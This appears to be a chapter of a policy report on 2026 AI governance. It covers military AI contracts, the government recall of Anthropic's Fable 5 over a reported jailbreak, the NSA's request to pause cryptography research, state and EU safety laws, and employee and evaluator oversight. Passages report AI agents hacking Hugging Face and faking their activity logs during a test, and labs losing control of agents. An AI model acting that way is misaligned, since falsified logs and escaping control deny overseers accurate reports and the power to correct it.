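In late April, Google agreed to let the military use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters summary of the reported terms, which Reuters couldn't verify. Under those terms, Google's system isn't meant for, and "should not be used for", domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google has no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Axios' *Congress stalls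 on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google must also adjust its safety settings when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it keeps control of its own.

The imaginary protest request would have a good chance of succeeding under these terms. The wording on human oversight could apply to surveillance as well as weapons, so the department might argue that mass surveillance is acceptable if an officer supervises it. Google couldn't veto a lawful use, and if its filters blocked the request, the government could ask it to change them. Legal experts cited by The Decoder thought the safety clauses were unenforceable. The clauses still have some use, because an official who ignored them would be violating terms the department had signed.

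About 600 Google employees signed a letter opposing the deal. Fortune (2026) contrasts this with 2018, when staff pressure ended the company's role in Maven. The signatories made up well under 1% of Google's workforce, though they numbered nearly as many as OpenAI's entire staff when it forced Altman's return in 2023. Google's rivals had also signed deals with the military by then, and the government had just punished the one developer that refused.

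In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner describes trying to stop the deal from inside the company. He says senior managers had insisted that Google wouldn't cave, and that Hassabis said afterwards that the AI principles "haven't changed". *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, October 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned later in the year over the company's existing military contracts. Neither departure is known to have changed the terms.

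### The agreements of May 2026

On 1 May the War Department announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says the companies will deploy their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reports that one of the two types of network holds information up to the secret level.

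The announcement doesn't give separate terms for each company, and Microsoft and Amazon may or may not have negotiated their own limits. Warren asked whether all eight companies had signed the same language, and whether the department had offered any of them narrower terms than it offered Anthropic. She also asked why the department had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model.

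SpaceX's agreement covers xAI, which had already reached a deal in February to put its Grok models on classified systems. In August the department added Grok and ChatGPT to its GenAI.mil platform, where Gemini was already available (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). xAI isn't known to have asked for any restriction on military use. The Intercept found no oversight section in the xAI and Google documents it received, but it was still waiting for their classified agreements, which may contain one.

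Meta, which wasn't among the eight, prohibited military use of its downloadable Llama models, but in November 2024 it made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without Meta seeing how they use it, so Meta is even less able than Anthropic to check what the military does.

### Why the companies agreed

OpenAI argues mainly for democratic control. In its principles, it says that accountable institutions, rather than "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI. Some critics of the contracts partly agree. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that private companies shouldn't set the limits on a state's use of force.

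But elected politicians have had little control over these agreements. Congress hasn't passed limits on military AI. Legislators also can't easily supervise contract limits they haven't read, and Warren complained that the department had refused to give Congress the terms. OpenAI partly answers the concern about political control by supporting legislation on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it signed before any such law existed. Astral Codex Ten adds that a human soldier can refuse an illegal order, and that this check disappears if machines always obey.

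A company that works with the military may also be able to influence it. OpenAI placed engineers with the department, agreed to join a working group on AI and privacy, and asked the government to offer the same terms to every developer. The March amendment is the best evidence for this argument, because a company without a contract couldn't have amended one. But outside pressure probably helped. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that ChatGPT uninstalls rose by nearly 300% in the days after the announcement, while Claude became the most popular app in the United States. The engineers' contractual job is to help the military use the system, and that may not encourage them to object to how the military uses it.

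Companies rarely say openly that a rival would take the work anyway, though Google came close when it described itself as one of "a broad consortium" of suppliers. The argument has some historical support, since Maven continued without Google, and in 2026 the military used Palantir's version to help choose targets in Iran.

Each company that accepts the department's terms makes it easier for the department to ignore the next refusal. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections. The department had agreed to Anthropic's restrictions in an earlier contract. If OpenAI and Google had both insisted on similar bans in February, the department might have accepted them again or relied on xAI instead.

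### Whether structure explains the answers

| Developer | Structure | Earlier promise | What the department wanted | What the developer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation; a trust elects most directors | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | All lawful uses | Refused to drop those two restrictions |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | No "military and warfare" use, until January 2024 | All lawful uses, and at one point "minimal refusal rates" | All lawful purposes, with a surveillance ban, a weaker weapons clause and its own filters |
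| Google | Ordinary corporation controlled by its founders | No weapons or abusive surveillance, until February 2025 | All lawful uses | Any lawful purpose, with no veto and adjustable filters, according to press reports |
| xAI | Subsidiary of SpaceX, which Elon Musk runs | None known | All lawful uses | Lawful operational use; full terms unpublished |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Ordinary corporations | Not compared here | Lawful operational use | Lawful operational use; full terms unpublished |
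| Meta | Ordinary corporation controlled by its founder | No military use of Llama | Unknown | An exception for US national security since 2024 |

The two developers with unusual governance structures got the firmest limits, which is consistent with the idea that structure helps developers keep limits in place. But only four developers in the table have a documented answer to the demand Anthropic faced, and only Anthropic refused. If one of the four had been equally likely to refuse as any other, there would have been a one-in-four chance that the single refusal was Anthropic's.

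The answers also weren't independent. OpenAI signed hours after the government banned Anthropic, and Google signed two months later, so both knew what could happen if they refused. Anthropic had to decide before the government had carried out its threat. The department may have been more willing to compromise with OpenAI because it needed to replace Anthropic quickly.

Leadership could explain the pattern just as well. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, designed the trust, and still run the company. They might have refused the Pentagon under an ordinary charter too. There is no publicly known case at any of these companies of directors overruling a chief executive who wanted to sign.

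The comparison does show that control by a nonprofit isn't enough to make a developer refuse an "all lawful uses" clause. It also didn't stop OpenAI from deleting its ban on military use in January 2024, when the nonprofit still managed the whole business and had a legal duty to put the mission ahead of profit.

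## When a government wants a model withheld

In February 2026 the US government punished Anthropic for restricting what the military could do with Claude. In June the Commerce Department made the company switch off two models three days after their launch because officials thought their safeguards were too weak. Users lost access within hours. In December the press reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had also asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause some of their research.

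### The launch and recall of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is better than nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations, much as it had with the earlier Mythos Preview. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and its classifiers blocked even many harmless questions about cybersecurity.

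Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours trying to defeat these safeguards before the launch. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that gets round a model's safeguards for a wide range of dangerous tasks.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, then found a narrower one. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on Thursday. Fortune (2026) reported that Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every laboratory's best models. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that night and the next morning, according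 to The Decoder.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at the company who said Anthropic got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a formal order requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model in any country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Fable was offline by about 10 p.m.

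### The charge of recklessness

A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerability (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the government had asked Dario Amodei to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that Amodei had refused (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). Another official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released Fable anyway.

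Anthropic doesn't dispute that last point. It had said at launch that probably no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and it says the government explicitly approved the release. It understood Amazon's technique to be little more than asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, which people who defend software do every day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5.

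This is good evidence that what Fable produced for Amazon was harmless. It is weaker evidence that the technique is harmless, because even a weak model can find easy flaws. If the same prompt worked on software with deeply hidden flaws, Fable might find some that Haiku would miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but the comparison it described used only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

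Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort they take, and how easily others could discover them. A plain request to fix some code would score low on added ability and probably high on ease of use and ease of discovery. The ease of the technique may have alarmed officials, while Anthropic's engineers noticed how little it would help an attacker.

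Mowshowitz argued in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there had been no real jailbreak, but that Anthropic should have taken Fable down anyway. A voluntary suspension over one weekend would have done little harm and might have let the company keep control of the decision. But it would also have taught officials that they could remove a model with a phone call and no stated reason.

### What legal authority the government used

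Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which his department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security noted that the department has regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This letter was not public until Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

As legal grounds, Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this fear some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using these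 grounds against all foreign persons, whatever their country or purpose.

It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. Someone in Toronto who sends Fable a question gets an answer but not the weights. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software isn't an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department didn't yet have it.

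The government could reply that foreign developers can copy a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own on the answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with reverse engineering, by which a determined engineer can recover source code from compiled software. The regulations don't treat giving compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so the essay argues that there is no reason to treat access to a model more strictly. The comparison is weaker if distillation is much easier than reverse engineering, and Anthropic itself had often warned that Chinese laboratories were using distillation.

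A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, complied with the order and negotiated. Fortune (2026) pointed out that open hostility with the administration could hinder the listing. The department withdrew the controls a week after the customer sued, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful.

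In his letter, Lutnick gave no details of the danger and didn't identify the military intelligence uses that the models would help with. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When legislators asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the department (S&P Global, 2026). CAISI's conclusions as of 12 June are still not public. Kessler also said the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, didn't have to approve the letter.

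### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 stayed offline even though it had much stronger safeguards. The difference makes sense if officials trusted a list of known customers more than they trusted a filter.

The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupted harmless coding work more often. According to Lutnick, quoted in *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on "protocols and standards and releases"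 for these and future models.

Anthropic's own list is more specific. The company promises to give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Neither version gives the government a formal veto over releases, but an informal objection now carries much more weight. Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June setting up a voluntary process in which developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the process.

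OpenAI had already limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in late June, at the government's request. Sam Altman said he did not object to extensive safety testing, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

### A safety measure or a punishment?

Anthropic was still fighting the government in court over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation when the order arrived. Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes, according to Fortune (2026).

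There are some reasons to doubt him. Jassy had warned Bessent about every developer's models, but only Anthropic received an order, and its rivals' models could reproduce what Amazon had found. Officials were also openly angry. One said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that people who had argued for giving Anthropic a chance now regretted it. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the same administration, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the government had acted "arbitrarily and abruptly".

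The government's later conduct looks less like revenge. It asked OpenAI to restrict a model within two weeks, although OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms. It lifted the controls soon after Anthropic built a fix, and the published terms don't mention surveillance or autonomous weapons, the two subjects of the Pentagon dispute. If the government had been using the controls as punishment, it would probably have asked for a concession on one of them.

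It is less clear why the order applied only to foreigners. A ban on foreigners is a poor remedy for a jailbreak, since an American criminal could use the jailbreak just as well. It fits better with a second motive reported in Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, the fear that China might get access to Mythos or distil it. But the Commerce Department controls exports, so officials in a hurry may have banned foreigners because that was the power they had.

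Real alarm therefore seems likelier than revenge, although distrust left over from the Pentagon dispute may explain why officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes and no details. Government records could settle much of this. A CAISI assessment completed before the order, comparing Fable with rival models, would be strong evidence of a safety motive. Messages about Anthropic's lawsuit or its public criticism would suggest revenge, as similar material did in the California case. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI already thought so on 12 June, the jailbreak alone can't explain the order.

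The government's response to the next jailbreak would also be informative. If officials learned of an equally serious flaw in a friendlier company's model and gave that company a month to fix it, the case that punishment was the motive here would be much stronger.

### The request to pause cryptography research

Cryptography protects online banking and private messages with mathematical problems that would take far too long to solve. In 2026 AI models got much better at attacking these problems. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were progressing much faster than expected. According to the article, the companies haven't broken the encryption, but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

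The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA, which breaks and protects codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause this research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of the report, says the NSA also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. VandeHei adds that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the results, and that it is unclear whether all the companies paused.

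OpenAI and Anthropic responded on 5 December with a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). They confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses don't affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies don't consider them an immediate threat. They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They also said they would not publish their methods and were adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks.

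The companies neither mentioned the NSA's request nor announced a pause. They defended testing models' cryptographic abilities before release, because finding a weakness early gives defenders time. But safeguards on internal models could stop most employees from doing this research while letting a few continue, which would be fairly close to what the NSA reportedly wanted.

The NSA then disputed the reports, saying it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 8 December 2026). That could be true even if the agency had asked for a pause, since cryptography is only a small part of AI research.

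### The case against slowing the research

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argued against a slowdown the day before the joint statement. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports care in disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing discovery itself. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed. She also doubts that a mathematical idea will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause in America wouldn't stop an adversary from finding the same weakness. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which *Fortune* disclosed, but her argument doesn't depend on her authority.

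Her case is strongest for research on the newer standards, because everyone is about to rely on them and it is much better to find a flaw before they do. It is weaker for the older systems. Once the government has told everyone to replace them, a better attack gives defenders little new to do until the replacement is finished, but it gives a thief something more valuable to steal. OpenAI and Anthropic don't expect to finish moving all their systems until the first half of 2027. More research could still show how urgent the move is, though a small team could probably find that out.

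Anthropic's own practice fits Goldwasser's distinction. In July it published two attacks found with Mythos Preview, described in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One was on a proposed signature scheme and the other on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher, so neither threatened a system in use. Anthropic kept its methods secret in December, when the weaknesses were in cryptography that people rely on.

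### Faster than a board

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Cryptography research |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government wanted | No use by foreign nationals without a licence | A launch limited to vetted partners | A pause, with later work limited to a small team |
| Form | Export control order | Request | Request, according to press reports |
| What the developers did | Shut both models down, then negotiated | Agreed | Restricted access and added safeguards, but announced no pause |

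Anthropic had approved Fable through its safety process, and government testers had helped examine it. The company and the officials still disagreed three days later, partly because Anthropic was judging whether Fable added much to the risk from models already on sale, while officials also had to consider who might be trying to get it. The officials may also have had intelligence that Anthropic couldn't see.

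Anthropic's board could have met by phone within the 90 minutes, but it would have had almost nothing to discuss, because the government hadn't explained the threat. It isn't known whether the directors met that day.

Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wants Congress to set up a transparent process based on technical facts. Such a process could still allow an emergency order if officials had to give the company their evidence within a few days and defend the order before a judge. In June the company had to negotiate with the department that had switched off its models.

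Government pressure may also be more common than is publicly known. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people realise, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He considers this sensible, but because it happens in secret, when a company delays a model and credits its safety standards, outsiders can't tell whether it was keeping its own release commitments or following an agency's private instructions.

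## Who can enforce a commitment from outside the company

Since January 2026, California law has required large AI developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. New York will have a similar rule from January 2027, and European regulators can already impose much larger fines. Investors can sue a listed company that misdescribes its safety practices, and employees can report a breach or quit over it. These groups can punish a company for breaking a commitment, but most of them can do little if the company rewrites the commitment instead.

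### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and that had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Each company must publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must not make misleading statements about whether it follows the framework. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

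Under SB 53, a company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards and can weaken them at any time, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, this might let a company drop a safeguard, release the model the next day and publish both four weeks later, though the attorney general could argue that the old text applies until the new one is public. The law doesn't require the justification to persuade anyone. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic was therefore able to withdraw its promise to pause by publishing a new policy with its reasons.

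There is a reasonable case for this freedom. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. If a legislature had set the required tests in 2025, some would probably be useless now.

New York's RAISE Act is very similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought the two laws closer. Large developers will have to implement, publish and follow their frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for each later one. But New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to Davis Wright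 Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It might use that power against frameworks that are too vague for a company to violate.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, whatever their own frameworks say. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to follow a safety framework, send it to the EU's AI Office, explain every update, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

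| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply? | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations, with revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ calculations |
| Must a company follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the code; otherwise it must show compliance another way |
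| Can it rewrite the framework? | Yes, if it publishes a justification within 30 days | Yes, on terms close to California's | Yes, with an explanation, but it must still meet the Act's own requirements |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more |
| When does it apply? | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

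The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which a company racing its rivals might fear more than a fine.

None of these laws would have helped Anthropic much in its dispute with the Pentagon. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and it excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. The European Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes.

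### Eight minutes of revenue

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. California's largest fine for one violation, $1 million, equals about eight minutes of that revenue, and New York's $3 million fine for a repeat violation equals about 24 minutes. If Anthropic earned that much every quarter, a European fine of 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion, or roughly 11 days' revenue.

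The hypothetical developer from the first section stood to gain $500 million by releasing its model early, and to lose $250 million in trust and staff. If California were certain to fine it $1 million and it faced no other penalty, it would still come out $249 million ahead. If its annual turnover were $20 billion, Europe could fine it up to $600 million, and the release would lose money on average once the chance of that fine passed about 42%.

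SB 53 may influence directors more than the size of its fines suggests. Delaware courts let directors weigh profit against safety, but not knowingly break the law because doing so is profitable. If a board approved a release after its lawyers warned that the release would violate the company's framework, the directors could lose the protection of the business judgment rule and might have to pay damages themselves. Before SB 53, the same vote would have been an ordinary business decision. The simplest way for a board to avoid this risk would be to amend the framework before approving the release.

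### Washington against the states

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order can't repeal a state law without a court ruling or an act of Congress. In August 2026, KPMG (2026) described a successful challenge as only a possibility.

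Illinois joined California and New York in mid-2026 with a law of its own. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that it also requires independent audits, which the other two states do not. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI supports using the three laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

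OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025, then asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026, a month after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. An expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. The company may well have been motivated by both the hack and this advantage.

### The first alleged breaches

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53 about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework. The group said the framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

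OpenAI replied that a model needed those safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said the company's tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive test for it and that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

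OpenAI clarified the rule in the safety report it published with the model. The timing is somewhat suspicious, because the stricter reading would have required more safeguards for that same release. SB 53 excuses statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but this exception doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework. If the clarification changed the rule, OpenAI could argue that it had published the change with a justification, as the law allows.

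The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public finding has followed either way, so the accusation remains unresolved.

The Hugging Face attack exposed a different weakness in SB 53, its high threshold for reporting incidents. The law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 700 agents took part in the attack, but an official told legislators that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Most of the law's categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. One other category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

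The agents had faked parts of their activity logs during a test of hacking ability, so officials could perhaps have read that category more broadly. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down.

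California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November under long-standing laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. He called the company's promises about safety and security deceptive (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The complaint says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major laboratory has found.

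The unfair competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. Eighty violations could cost each defendant up to $200,000. If a court counted one violation for each of a million Californians who had seen a misleading promise, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. If he wins on deception, the state could also enforce safety promises made by developers too small for SB 53 to cover. Companies might then promise less, or promise more vaguely.

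Other states besides California are also using consumer law. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses them of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. By November, at least eight states were suing over harm to ChatGPT's users. The courts haven't decided in any of these cases whether OpenAI broke the law.

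### What a listed company tells investors

Anthropic's stock market listing gave many more people a reason to check what it says about safety. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement was materially false or misleading, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For later statements, investors generally have to prove that the company misled them intentionally or recklessly, and that the deception caused their loss.

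Suppose a company says in its filing that every model passes a certain test before release, but managers have secretly waived the test twice. The news comes out and the shares fall 10% below the offer price. In an offering the size of Anthropic's, which it expected to bring in about $117 billion, buyers would have lost $11.7 billion. That is more than 10,000 times California's largest fine for one violation, though the company could reduce the damages by proving that part of the fall had other causes.

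However, securities law protects investors, who may not mind a broken safety commitment. If a company skips a test and its shares rise, its stockholders have no loss to recover. Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on general statements such as "we take safety seriously", so lawyers have a reason to replace specific promises with general ones. And a company hasn't misled anyone if it openly announces that it is dropping a safeguard.

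The duty to inform investors can still lead a company to disclose useful information. About three months before its next Risk Report was due, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

Anthropic also warns investors in its S-1 that its positions on safety may bring political retaliation, and the Pentagon's ban is an example. The warning helps Anthropic keep its use restrictions, because stockholders who lose money over another refusal will find it hard to argue that the company hid the risk. A developer could also warn investors that its policies may change, which would protect it in much the same way if it later abandoned a commitment.

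### What employees can report

Employees often know about a breach long before a regulator does, but speaking about it can be risky. In May 2024, Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had worked on governance, refused to sign. Within days of the report, CEO Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the equity clause, and OpenAI released most former employees from the promise.

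In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to stop using such agreements to silence criticism about risks, and to let staff report those risks anonymously. SB 53 now requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel and share the reports with directors at least once a quarter. Such reports might have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023, who felt they couldn't rely on what their chief executive told them.

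SB 53 also forbids retaliation against "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. A California State Assembly analysis shows that the amendments removed contractors, who do much of the testing at some companies. An engineer on a product team who noticed a skipped test probably wouldn't qualify either.

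The criticism is fair, but "illusion" overstates it. SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place, and that law protects any employee who reports a legal violation to the authorities. Because breaking a published framework is now a violation, an engineer on a product team has some protection too. That protection doesn't clearly extend to telling a journalist, which is what worked at OpenAI. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

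### Has staff pressure changed a decision?

Pressure from employees has changed a few company decisions. Google dropped Project Maven after staff protests in 2018, and OpenAI's staff secured Sam Altman's return in 2023, though that didn't involve a safety commitment. OpenAI also dropped its non-disparagement terms for departing employees, but only after at least one had refused to sign, documents had leaked, and the company had faced several days of bad publicity.

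Employees had less success in 2026. In February, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their leaders to refuse the Pentagon's demands, as Anthropic was doing. Both companies accepted an "all lawful uses" clause anyway. In March, more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. They argued that developers' own restrictions are an important safeguard while there is so little law on AI. Anthropic won in California, but Judge Lin relied mainly on the government's own records and might easily have ruled the same way without the brief.

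OpenAI tightened its surveillance clause three days after signing. Staff unease may have contributed, but it is hard to tell how much because customers were deleting ChatGPT at the same time.

By September, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development. Mission Local reported that an Anthropic researcher had publicly quit over AI's risks. Anthropic delayed its next training run in November, but Dario Amodei had his own reasons for wanting a slowdown. No public evidence shows that the letter changed his mind.

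Employees seem to have the most influence when losing them would stop the work, as it would have at OpenAI in 2023. A letter from a small fraction of Google's workforce is much easier to ignore, especially if the people who sign it stay. Employees who own shares may hesitate to demand a delay that would make them poorer. Employees probably also affect many smaller decisions that never become public, such as whether a team gets another week for testing, so the public record may understate their influence.

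### Evaluators and the Paris Call

Outside evaluators can examine things that regulators and journalists can't, but usually only if the developer lets them in. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated the Hugging Face attack for a report published in late August. OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had responded.

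Those questions matter most for judging whether OpenAI kept its commitments. METR could have refused the terms, as it could have when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, but then the public would have learned even less. An evaluator that publishes harsh conclusions may also worry that it won't get access next time.

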